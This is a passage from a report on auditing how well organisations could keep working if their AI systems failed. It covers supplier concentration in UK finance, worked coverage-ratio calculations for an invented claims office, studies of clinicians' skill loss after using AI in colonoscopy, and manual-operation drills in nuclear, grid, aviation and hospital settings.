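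Planners can identify many fallbacks that exist only on paper by asking for the names of the people who would do the work. They can then call those people and ask when they last did it without AI and what equipment they would need. They should also check whether several plans rely on the same people. In the payments office's register, the same four employees are listed as the fallback for screening payments, checking flagged payments and answering the telephone. They could cover any one of these jobs, but if all three AI components failed on the same morning, two of the jobs would have no one to do them.

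Like other input indicators, these desk checks are much better at finding missing people than missing skill.

### Many firms, few suppliers

A register may also show that one company supports many services. In Shelby's third example, a single AI developer provides the model behind a firm's customer assistant, several internal tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. The firm might not consider any one of these uses critical, but it would lose them all if the model became unavailable. He recommends assessing the provider as a whole, because assessments of individual systems can't reveal this shared dependence.

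The same thing happens between firms, where it is harder to see. Suppose the payments office signs up a second fraud-software firm as a backup, and each of the two products is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both run on the same developer's model and that model causes all their outages, they are down together the full 1% of the time, or nearly 88 hours a year. The second supplier then gives the office no protection against outages, and the office won't know this unless its register includes its suppliers' suppliers.

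The latest figures on shared suppliers in UK finance come from the same joint survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning the most important, the share rose from 35% to 53%. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported relationships with such companies. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three providers' share at 73% for cloud services and 44% for AI models, so the supply of models was less concentrated that year.

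According to Wraight, 40% of firms rate dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% do when they look one to three years ahead. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that relying on a handful of frontier AI providers for cyber defence could create a new kind of concentration risk. It adds that a shared supplier may shut down its service as a precaution, which would affect several institutions at once, and that suppliers might be unable to help all their clients at the same time in a severe incident. This is a problem for any plan that relies on switching providers, because a bank that rehearsed the switch alone might have to make it on the same day as all its competitors.

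Governments have responded by supervising some of the suppliers. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the company and can make rules for it, demand information and take enforcement action. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), these companies must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight,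 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as computing, but none of the nine is mainly an AI developer. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that a provider of AI services could be designated if its failure would endanger financial stability.

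The European Union has a similar list under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. It designated 19 companies in November 2025, including cloud companies, telecoms providers, consulting firms and sellers of market data, and still listed 19 in July 2026 (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). The list includes some EU subsidiaries, but regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, according to Clancy and Pielichata (2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). The trade publication A-Team Insight thought it more telling that disruptive incidents had come from providers that weren't on the list. Third parties of all kinds caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the Act (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

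These regimes should make suppliers less likely to fail, but they don't require anyone to keep staff who could work without those suppliers. A less concentrated market would reduce the harm from one developer's failure, but it wouldn't increase the number of people who can, for example, screen payments by hand. The most useful change for residual human capacity may be a UK rule that, from 2027, will require financial firms to give regulators more detailed information about the third parties they rely on. This could reveal shared suppliers that no single firm can see.

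### What adoption surveys can show

From the outside, very few organisations appear to have a register like the one described here. Without one, adoption surveys can still show how widely AI has spread, how fast its use is growing and which industries to examine first. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use it at work, which can also pick up use that employers don't know about. Neither question covers what would happen if the AI were gone, so the answers can't replace a register.

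When software takes over a task completely, the number of employees who use AI for that task can fall to zero just when dependence is greatest. A nurse who uses AI every day to tidy up notes could stop tomorrow with little harm to patients. Montefiore's utilization review would be much harder to restore, yet it would hardly affect either survey. The hospital counts as one business that uses AI, whether for notes or for a whole department's work, and the twelve nurses who lost their jobs no longer answer questions about using AI there.

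The UK survey comes closer because it distinguishes important systems from trivial ones, but its percentages need careful reading. Firms rated more AI systems as highly material in 2026 than in 2024, but the share of systems with that rating fell from 16% to about 7%. The total must have more than doubled, and the share fell because firms had added so many minor tools, not because they depended less on AI. The share of respondents using AI rose from 75% to 86%, but the regulators caution that the two surveys differed in scope and covered different firms. Not every firm had to take part, since Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) described firms as "encouraged" to respond.

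Figures on autonomy are also easy to misread. According to DIGIT, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. Most used them to support people's decisions. This suggests that people are still involved in most of these processes, but it doesn't show that they could do the work without the agents, since an employee who approves an agent's recommendations may never have had to produce one.

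## Counting the people who could still do the work

A dependency register might list "staff assess the claim themselves" as the way to do the work without AI. To turn that entry into a coverage ratio, an auditor must find out how many people could take over on a given morning and how much each would get done. Most employers can produce a headcount within minutes, but it will usually be too high because it includes people who are on holiday, who last did the work unaided years ago, or who have never done it unaided.

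### From workload to coverage ratio

Take an invented insurance office that handles 12,000 claims a day. An AI system assesses most of them, and 140 employees deal with the rest. If the AI were gone for a short time, 60% of the claims could wait, so the office has set its minimum at 40%, or 4,800 a day. An auditor can get to the coverage ratio by establishing seven quantities in order:

| Quantity | Claims office |
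|---|---|
| Workload without AI | 12,000 cases a day, of which 4,800 can't wait |
| Time per case, unaided | 20 minutes, so one person does 19.5 cases in 390 working minutes |
| People needed | 4,800 ÷ 19.5, or 247 at their desks |
| People employed | 140 |
| People who have done the task unaided in the past year | 90 |
| Of those, people available on a given day | 80%, or 72 |
| People in training | 30 new recruits, outside the 140 and not yet able to work alone |

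The 72 people could handle 1,404 cases a day, a coverage ratio of 1,404 ÷ 4,800, or 0.29. Using headcount alone would have given 140 × 19.5 = 2,730 cases and a ratio of about 0.57. A manager relying on the higher figure would think the office needed somewhat less than twice its capacity, when it needs more than three times.

Part of the difference is ordinary absence, which brings 0.57 down to 0.46. The rest comes from leaving out the 50 employees who haven't worked unaided in the past year. Refresher training could probably recover some of that. But even if all 50 returned to full competence, the ratio would only return to 0.46, because 140 people are too few regardless of their skill.

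The workload and the time per case are both easy to get wrong. The AI may be doing work that nobody counts as a case, such as merging duplicate claims or answering customers who want to know how their claim is going. Without the AI, those customers would telephone. Staff now see mostly the difficult claims, so their current average time is too long for an ordinary one, while a figure from before the AI arrived comes from people in full practice. The auditor would do better to time people working unaided on a random sample of all claims. If they took 25 minutes a case, each person would do 15.6 cases and the ratio would drop to 0.23.

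The trainees come last because they can lower the ratio before they raise it. If every three trainees need one experienced supervisor, the 30 trainees take up ten of the 72 experienced employees. The remaining 62 handle 1,209 cases, a ratio of 0.25. Once the trainees can work alone, 24 of them will be present on an average day, and the ratio will rise to 0.39. In a real emergency, managers would be tempted to stop the training and put the ten supervisors back on claims, which would help that week but lengthen the rebuild time.

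### Testing skill instead of asking about it

"Has worked unaided in the past year" doesn't show how well people did the work. Asking them isn't reliable either, since workers and managers can both fail to notice that a skill has gone, as *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* warned. An *unaided work sample* measures skill more directly. The office gives each person 40 past claims with known correct outcomes, disables the AI, and scores both accuracy and speed. It should draw the claims at random from all those it received, including the simple ones that staff no longer see. It should also choose who takes part, because volunteers are likely to be people confident of doing well.

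Suppose the 90 employees get 87% of the claims right. Nobody can tell from this alone whether they have lost skill, since they may never have done better. The office needs a baseline from before it adopted the AI, perhaps from old quality checks. If those show 93% on similar claims, accuracy has dropped by six points. An office without such records can compare *matched groups* by giving the same claims to people of similar experience at a branch that hasn't adopted the AI. This is weaker evidence, because one branch may always have been better. An office that hasn't yet adopted the AI can avoid the problem by testing everybody first, then introducing it in one branch at a time.

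The scores then go back into the staffing calculation. If 15 of the 90 fall below the office's correctness threshold, 75 remain, of whom 60 are at work on an average day, and the ratio drops from 0.29 to 0.24. If the test also shows that they need 24 minutes a case, the ratio drops further, to 0.20. These group results are fairly reliable because they rest on 3,600 decisions, but one person's score rests on only 40 claims and is much less precise. Someone who gets 90% right in the long run could easily score 82% or 98% on a given set, so managers shouldn't use one test to decide anybody's career.

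### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known test of this kind took place in four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate goes with better cancer prevention. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because they were taking part in a randomised trial, the system switched on or off according to the date, and doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

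The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before they had the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. When the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, which was higher than the doctors' rate without it in the same period but no higher than their rate before they had it.

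Several features of the design are worth copying. Budzyń and colleagues included only doctors who had worked both before and after the AI arrived, so they were comparing the same people. They used real patients and an outcome that matters to health. Whether the AI was on depended on the date, so doctors couldn't save the difficult patients for AI days. The study also left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. A claims office could do much the same by switching its AI off for a random selection of claims every week and checking the decisions later.

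The study's main weakness is that the centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so it couldn't rule out hurrying. It also had no comparison group of similar doctors who never got the AI, so it couldn't show whether detection rates would have fallen that winter without it.

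Other details also call for caution. The rate fell furthest in the two centres where it had been highest, as would happen if their autumn rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed the same. Most doctors did worse in the second period, but none did enough examinations for a reliable individual result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations, and its search found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

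### Later results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it and after they gave it up. (Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian study.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between before and after almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for which doctor did each examination.

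The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using the AI on other days when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians did their unaided examinations on average about four months after those with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI use may weaken unaided performance only temporarily. If they are right, the Polish figure is closer to what a hospital would see in the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian figure is closer to what it would see some months after a withdrawal. In that case, a service with a decent long-term coverage ratio could still perform badly in the first week without AI.

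*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a single Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The study matched 2,356 examinations with AI to the same number without it, from 2021 to 2023. Detection without the AI did not decline, and it continued to improve among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), many more than the Polish and Norwegian studies did. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by the AI.

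An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described the Japanese result as reassuring but noted that the study included no beginners and that some of the AI's developers were on the research team. It also attributed the Polish decline especially to "less experienced endoscopists". This can't be right, because all 19 had done over 2,000 examinations.

Because the results are so mixed, an auditor can't apply a standard discount for lost skill from the literature to a headcount, and each service has to test its own people. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. They doubt that a lower unaided score is always a bad sign. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may give more attention to other parts of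 the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. They argue that this shift in skill becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve what people would need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a fair defence of the doctors, but it doesn't help a patient whose adenoma goes unnoticed during an outage, so the coverage ratio should still use the unaided score.

### Rules that count recent practice

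Some professions already count recent practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*, a US airline may not use a pilot who hasn't made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aeroplane in the preceding 90 days. Landings in an approved simulator can count. A more general rule, *Recent flight experience*, sets the same numbers for anyone in command of an aircraft carrying other people, and requires that the pilot alone handled the controls.

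To keep a licence active, a nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*. The shifts count only if the operator holds a post on the crew that requires a licence, so office work doesn't count. Operators who fall short keep their licences, but before returning to the controls they must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant and all the shift handover procedures.

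An operator could work seven uneventful shifts and learn very little, which is presumably one reason operators must also take tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2024) requires an operating test every calendar year and a written examination in each 24-month training programme. These requirements may change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) lists the operator-licence rules among those under revision, and in September the agency proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

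By these standards, the claims office's rule is lax. It counts anyone who has worked unaided in the past year, even for one afternoon eleven months ago. Suppose the office instead requires employees to have processed 20 claims unaided in the past quarter, and 55 meet the requirement. On an average day 44 of them are present, and the ratio falls from 0.29 to 0.18, though the staff haven't changed. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the office publishes its recency rule with it.

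Twenty is a guess. To find a better number, the office could compare people's test scores with how recently and how often they had practised, and see where the scores begin to drop. It should count only claims that people decided with the AI disabled, since approving the AI's recommendations isn't practice.

Practising on twenty claims a quarter takes each person 400 minutes, or about one working day. For all 140 employees, that is about 140 working days a quarter, less than 2% of their time. To get its 50 lapsed employees back into practice, an office could adopt the reactor operators' 40 hours and have each employee spend a week working unaided beside a practised colleague. Neither measure addresses the shortage of people, which is the more expensive part of the gap to close.

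### Scoring each person's dependence

Some researchers have proposed measuring dependence on AI person by person, which would let an employer spot trouble without working through a whole staffing audit. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, define a *dependency ratio*:

dependency ratio = quality of the AI's work alone ÷ quality of the person's and the AI's work together

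They suggest reading a value below 0.5 as human-dominant, 0.5 to 0.8 as balanced, and 0.8 to 1 as AI-dominated. Above 1, the person and the AI together do worse than the AI would alone. They describe these cutoffs as heuristic.

The formula leaves out how well the person would do alone. Suppose the claims office's AI gets 90% of claims right by itself, and 95% when an employee checks its work. The dependency ratio is 0.95, well inside the AI-dominated range. That warning is appropriate for an employee who would get 50% right without the AI, but the ratio is also 0.95 for a colleague who would get 92%. If the supplier improves the AI, both ratios may go up even though neither employee has become less skilled.

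A low ratio can be just as misleading. Suppose another AI tool gathers the documents for a claim but is poor at deciding it. It gets only 40% of claims right alone, and 85% when an employee makes the decisions. The ratio is 0.47, which is classed as human-dominant, yet the employee may not know where to find the documents. In other jobs, nobody can calculate the ratio. The AI in the Polish centres marks growths on a screen and can't examine a patient by itself, so it has no solo score to use as the numerator.

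Another of their measures, the *human cognitive drift rate*, is much closer to what an auditor needs. It is the change in a person's unaided performance between two tests with the AI off, divided by the time between them. If the claims staff's accuracy fell from 93% to 87% over two years, the drift rate would be −3 percentage points a year. Di Santi and Florida propose that an organisation should improve the joint performance of people and AI only to the extent that this rate stays at zero or above. The claims office would fail that condition even if its service to customers were better than ever.

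A drift rate calculated from two tests shows how much people's unaided performance has changed, but not whether it will keep changing. The fall in the Polish centres works out at about 24 points a year, and if it had continued at that rate, the doctors would have stopped finding any adenomas within eleven months. A drift rate of zero can also mean that a person had no skill to lose. A recruit who couldn't assess a claim alone last year and still can't has a rate of zero, which the framework classes as amplification of human ability. An auditor should therefore report the level of unaided performance as well as the drift rate.

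Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation, where the measures distinguished three patterns of reliance on AI. In the basic version, the person and the AI together never outperformed the better of the two working alone, even when the simulated people lost no skill. The pair did so only after the researchers added a term that let human skill contribute to the joint result. The formulas therefore behave sensibly under assumptions the researchers chose, but the simulation doesn't show whether the formulas would predict how real employees cope without their AI.

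### Tacit knowledge, supervisors and entrants

Counting only people who have practised recently and passed a test still treats them as interchangeable. In the claims office, one employee may remember which garages inflate their repair bills, and another may know why the office stopped accepting a certain kind of medical report. This is *tacit knowledge*, which people use in their work but haven't written down. The AI may have learned the same patterns from old claims, but in a form that nobody can extract.

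Auditors can find some of it by including claims in the work sample that nobody could settle from the manual alone, and by noting whom people ask for help. If most of the 72 go to the same three colleagues, the office is more fragile than its ratio suggests. The loss of three average employees would lower the ratio from 0.29 to 0.28, but if these three left, everyone else could slow down too.

The number of experienced supervisors is a separate limit. Supervisors share out the work, check unusual decisions and approve large payments, and supervising people who assess claims is a different job from overseeing software that does. Suppose each supervisor can look after 12 people. The office needs six for its 72 people, and if only four have ever supervised unaided work, it can safely put 48 people on claims. They would handle 936 cases, for a ratio of about 0.20. This shortage is hard to see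 in staff records, because a supervisor promoted after the AI arrived has the same title as one who ran the old department. Individual work samples can't reveal it either, but an exercise with the whole team could.

Entrants who learned the job with AI from the start are the hardest to assess, because they have no unaided baseline for a before-and-after comparison. The office can instead compare them with earlier recruits at the same stage, if it kept those recruits' training results. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainee endoscopists may learn to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps, and so never learn to search the way the best doctors do. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off and studies that follow young doctors over time.

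The evidence on trainees is thin, though some of it is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally, but the study had only six participants. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial showed no lasting loss, but all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer after giving up the AI. Neither study can show what would happen in a profession where nobody had learned to do the task unaided in the past ten years.

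New staff can greatly change a service's capacity to work without AI, even if its headcount stays the same. Suppose 12 of the claims office's 90 practised employees leave each year, and the office replaces them with people who have only ever worked with the AI. After three years, the office still employs 140 people, and its ratio based on headcount is still 0.57. But only 54 of the 140 have assessed a claim alone in the past year. On an average day, 43 of those 54 are at work, so the coverage ratio is about 0.18.

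## How nuclear plants, grids, airlines and hospitals test manual operation

Team drills can show whether a whole team would get the work done when something goes wrong, which staff records and individual work samples can't. Industries where failure can kill people have run such drills for decades. Nobody designed these drills with AI in mind, and few test people working without computers, but some produce regular figures with pass marks. The most useful figures to copy are probably the two percentages that US nuclear plants report.

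### Two percentages for nuclear emergencies

In an accident at a US nuclear plant, some of the staff take up posts in an emergency response organisation. Their most urgent jobs are to classify the emergency (decide which official level of severity it has reached), notify state or local authorities, and recommend whether the public should shelter or evacuate. Plants practise these jobs in drills and report the results to the NRC every quarter. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formulas, which both cover the previous eight quarters:

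drill performance = classifications, notifications and recommendations that were timely and accurate ÷ all opportunities to make them

drill participation = key staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event ÷ all key staff

| Indicator | Green | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill performance | 90% or more | Below 90% | Below 70% |
| Drill participation | 80% or more | Below 80% | Below 60% |

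A Green plant corrects its own problems under routine inspection. White means performance is outside the normal range but still acceptable, and the NRC may look more closely. At Yellow, the NRC must take specific action. Unlike some other indicators, the one for drills has no Red level for unacceptable performance. Plants report the drill figures voluntarily, so the NRC's staff thought inspectors should make that judgement.

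The NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote the counting rules together, according to NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*. NEI (2013) generally defines "timely" as within 15 minutes. Staff have 15 minutes to classify the emergency once their instruments show that it has reached a given level, and another 15 to begin notifying the first outside authority. They must also fill in the notification form correctly, with details such as the wind direction and whether radioactive material is escaping. An emergency of the most serious class creates four opportunities, because staff have to classify it, report it, work out a recommendation for the public and report that recommendation. A wrong classification counts as only one failure, because the later steps depend on it.

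Several rules make the score harder to manipulate. A plant must name in advance the drills it will count, and it can't remove a result just because the crew did badly. If the person running the drill coaches someone towards the right answer, that opportunity counts as a failure. An employee who holds two key posts counts twice in the total and generally needs practice in both. However, staff can still get credit for participating without making any of the timed decisions themselves, because the evaluation covers the crew as a whole.

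The NRC measures drill participation as well as performance because a plant could otherwise score well by sending the same few people every year, after coaching them through what the NRC calls "dress rehearsals". A participation rate alone would not reveal poor performance. For posts that involve classifying, notifying or recommending, the rules therefore count participation only if the results also go into the performance score. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, collects a similar participation figure over eight quarters, using its *Emergency Response Organization (ERO) Drill Participation Index* form.

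### Where the 90% came from

Anyone who sets a pass mark for AI-off exercises will have little past data to go on. The NRC had a similar problem in the late 1990s. It had inspection reports on emergency exercises from 1994 to 1997, but the inspectors hadn't counted successes. The staff assumed that each exercise had offered ten opportunities and that inspectors would have written down any significant failure, so they counted every opportunity without a reported failure as a success. This gave them 1,410 opportunities and 51 failures, a success rate of about 96%.

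To estimate how far a normal plant might fall below 96%, they used the square root of the average success rate as the standard deviation, which came to 9.7 percentage points. Subtracting one standard deviation gave about 87%, which they rounded up to 90% for the White threshold. Subtracting three gave 67%, which they rounded up to 70% for Yellow.

The NRC concedes that this may not be a rigorous use of the standard deviation, and a rough calculation shows that it isn't. The NRC estimates that a typical plant has about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over the two years. If each has a 96% chance of success, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so 90% is more than three standard deviations below the average. An ordinary plant would therefore almost never turn White by chance, but a plant whose failure rate had doubled from 4% to 8% would probably still be Green.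 Real scores would vary more than this because failures can cluster when one drill goes badly. Even so, the indicator is better at identifying a crew that has become poor than at detecting a gradual loss of skill, which someone measuring the effects of AI would most want to detect.

There was no usable historical data on participation. The NRC proposed a threshold of 80% and the industry accepted it, although some inspectors thought it too lenient to be meaningful. The NRC compared the performance indicator with what it already knew about 70 plants, and the plants that scored badly were generally those whose emergency preparedness had been getting worse. However, this comparison used data from the same four years as the data used to set its threshold, so it was a weak test of whether the indicator could identify plants that would decline later.

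The NRC decided against counting completed training, because finishing a course doesn't ensure that someone can perform. It also rejected the share of drill objectives met, because plants differ in how many objectives they set and how they judge success. A company might well offer either figure as proof that its staff could manage without AI.

A plant can also raise its score by holding more drills. A plant that succeeded at 106 of 120 opportunities would score 88.3% and be rated White. If it held extra drills and its crews got the next 20 right, it would have 126 out of 140, exactly 90%, and be Green again. The NRC's staff discussed limiting the number of opportunities that count but came to see the loophole as an advantage, since it rewards plants for practising. That makes sense if the crews who get the extra practice are the ones who would respond to a real emergency. An employer could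 raise its score in the same way by giving a small team extra AI-off practice, while the rest of its staff kept losing the skill. The participation rate would reveal this only if it covered everyone the fallback plan relies on.

### Observers who keep their findings to themselves

Each plant holds a full exercise every two years, and NRC inspectors spend 80 to 85 hours evaluating it. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), in force since July 1, inspectors note the weaknesses they see but don't share them with the plant until it has finished its own critique and senior managers have reviewed the conclusions. They then compare their findings with the plant's. If the plant missed a weakness the inspectors saw, its critique may be at fault. An organisation whose AI fails unexpectedly won't have inspectors there, so it must be able to notice its own mistakes.

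Inspectors also watch for prompting that could hide a weakness. If a plant reuses much of a scenario that the same people recently rehearsed, the NRC may ask for a remedial exercise. When an old weakness does not reappear, inspectors are told to be sceptical, because a single success by "one well-drilled team" doesn't prove that the plant has solved the problem.

The exercise mostly leaves out ordinary trade skills. An electrician who does electrical work in an emergency is doing the usual job, and the NRC expects the plant to have trained its electricians outside the exercise. This is reasonable in a nuclear plant, where electricians work with their hands every week. But in an office that has given its everyday judgements to AI, an exercise most needs to test those judgements.

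The NRC is now inspecting plants less. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed that the NRC inspect drill evaluation, and check the emergency figures that plants report, once every two years instead of once a year. The Commission approved the changes on March 25 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). These and other changes, including planned ones to security inspections, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. By 2028 the plants will also take over leading the mock attacks that test their guards, and the NRC will observe, according to *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026).

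The consequences of a poor result have become milder too. Several White results together could once move a plant into a category with closer supervision. In January 2026 the Commission decided to end this for plants already in the second category, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). The drill indicators have stayed in place. King's staff gave up on a complete overhaul of the indicators and planned to review them one at a time. The industry's two recent proposals to abolish indicators, noted by the NRC, concern complicated reactor shutdowns and safety systems.

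Another emergency indicator tracked whether warning sirens worked until the end of 2024. Authorities are expected to replace sirens with a national public alert system, and since January 2025 the indicator has counted how often a plant's emergency centres or essential response equipment are out of action for more than 168 hours with nothing to compensate. One such case in a quarter turns the indicator White, and three turn it Yellow. An AI-off exercise held when conditions are good could miss a similar problem, such as a rules engine that hasn't worked for a month.

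King supports the cuts with evidence that plants have improved. Across all the indicators, the average number of results worse than Green fell by 86% between 2000–2014 and 2015–2024. Every such result in the later period involved a disturbance in a reactor's operation, so no plant's drill scores fell below Green in those ten years. The crews may be very good, but plants may also have learned exactly what it takes to stay above 90%, and the indicator doesn't show how much each explains. It may have kept standards up, but its colours are now nearly useless for ranking plants.

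### Backup control rooms and dead grids

Electricity operators in North America follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which become enforceable in the United States when FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. One standard covers the loss of a control centre, the room from which staff balance supply and demand and watch the transmission lines. *Standard EOP-008-1* requires a yearly test of the operator's plan for switching to a backup, in which staff measure how long the switch takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. The later version, *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, requires a plan that completes the switch within two hours.

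Another standard, EOP-005-3, covers restarting a grid after a blackout. NERC's *Requirements and Measurements* describes the restoration plan that each transmission operator needs for this. The plan relies on "blackstart" generators, which can start without power from the grid. A companion standard, EOP-006-3, makes regional coordinators hold drills. The main requirements are:

| Test or training | How often | Minimum length |
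|---|---|---|
| Run the grid from the backup control centre | Every year | Two continuous hours |
| Start each blackstart generator without help from the grid | Every three calendar years | Set by the transmission operator |
| Train control-room staff in restoration | Every year | None set |
| Train field staff who would do unfamiliar switching work | Every two calendar years | Two hours |
| Hold a regional restoration drill or simulation | Twice a calendar year | None set |

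The control-centre test mostly doesn't test manual operation, because staff do their usual work in another building, where the backup centre has its own software, data links, telephones and power supply. In AI terms, this resembles a provider switch. An operator could pass every year even if its staff could not do the work without the software. The standards also include no score for the quality of staff decisions during those two hours.

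One requirement that would transfer well is that the primary and backup centres must not depend on each other for the functions the standards require. The payments office would fail an equivalent rule because its fallback staff relied on summaries from the same developer's model. A tester could check for this dependence by disabling everything that uses the model, including the tools the staff would use.

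The restart standard covers a more complete loss. Operators can't black out a region for practice, so they test real generators one by one and rehearse the whole recovery in drills or simulations. A country could hardly turn off all its AI systems on the same day either, but it could test single services for real and simulate how they would compete for staff. The simulation would depend on assumptions, but output measured in the real tests would make some of them less arbitrary.

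### How much pilots fly by hand

Airline pilots must have made a certain number of recent takeoffs and landings, but this doesn't show how long they flew by hand. A pilot can switch on the autopilot soon after takeoff and leave it on until shortly before landing. After an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert in 2013 encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The FAA expanded this advice in a 2022 circular on managing an aircraft's flight path. Both documents are advisory, and neither sets a pass mark comparable to the NRC's 90%.

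The Department of Transportation's inspector general examined the FAA's supervision in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). The FAA had by then been encouraging manual flying for three years, but the audit found that it wasn't well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The audit also found that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing pilots' manual skills or their ability to monitor the automation, and hadn't made sure that airlines' training focused enough on manual flying.

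This is more a failure of record-keeping than of technology, because airliners' flight recorders already register whether the autopilot is engaged. An office could similarly log every case an employee completes with the AI disabled. Without such a log, a policy that encourages staff to practise is only an input indicator, like a written fallback plan.

Counting hours of manual flying would not be enough. A pilot who flies by hand on clear mornings gets little practice for a storm with failing instruments. Airlines use simulators for that, so an instructor can create the difficult case and watch what the pilot does. It would also make sense to count ordinary practice and test rare situations separately for work normally done with AI, since staff who practise without it on whatever cases arrive may not meet a hard one for months.

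### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations of working without a tool they rely on, because staff turn to paper when electronic records go down for maintenance, software faults or cyberattacks. The US health department's SAFER Guides, checklists for the safe use of electronic records that it revised in 2025, include one on contingency planning. The contingency planning guide recommends keeping paper forms to replace the main electronic functions, and training and testing staff in downtime procedures. Each hospital assesses itself, and the guides set no pass mark for how quickly or accurately staff must work on paper.

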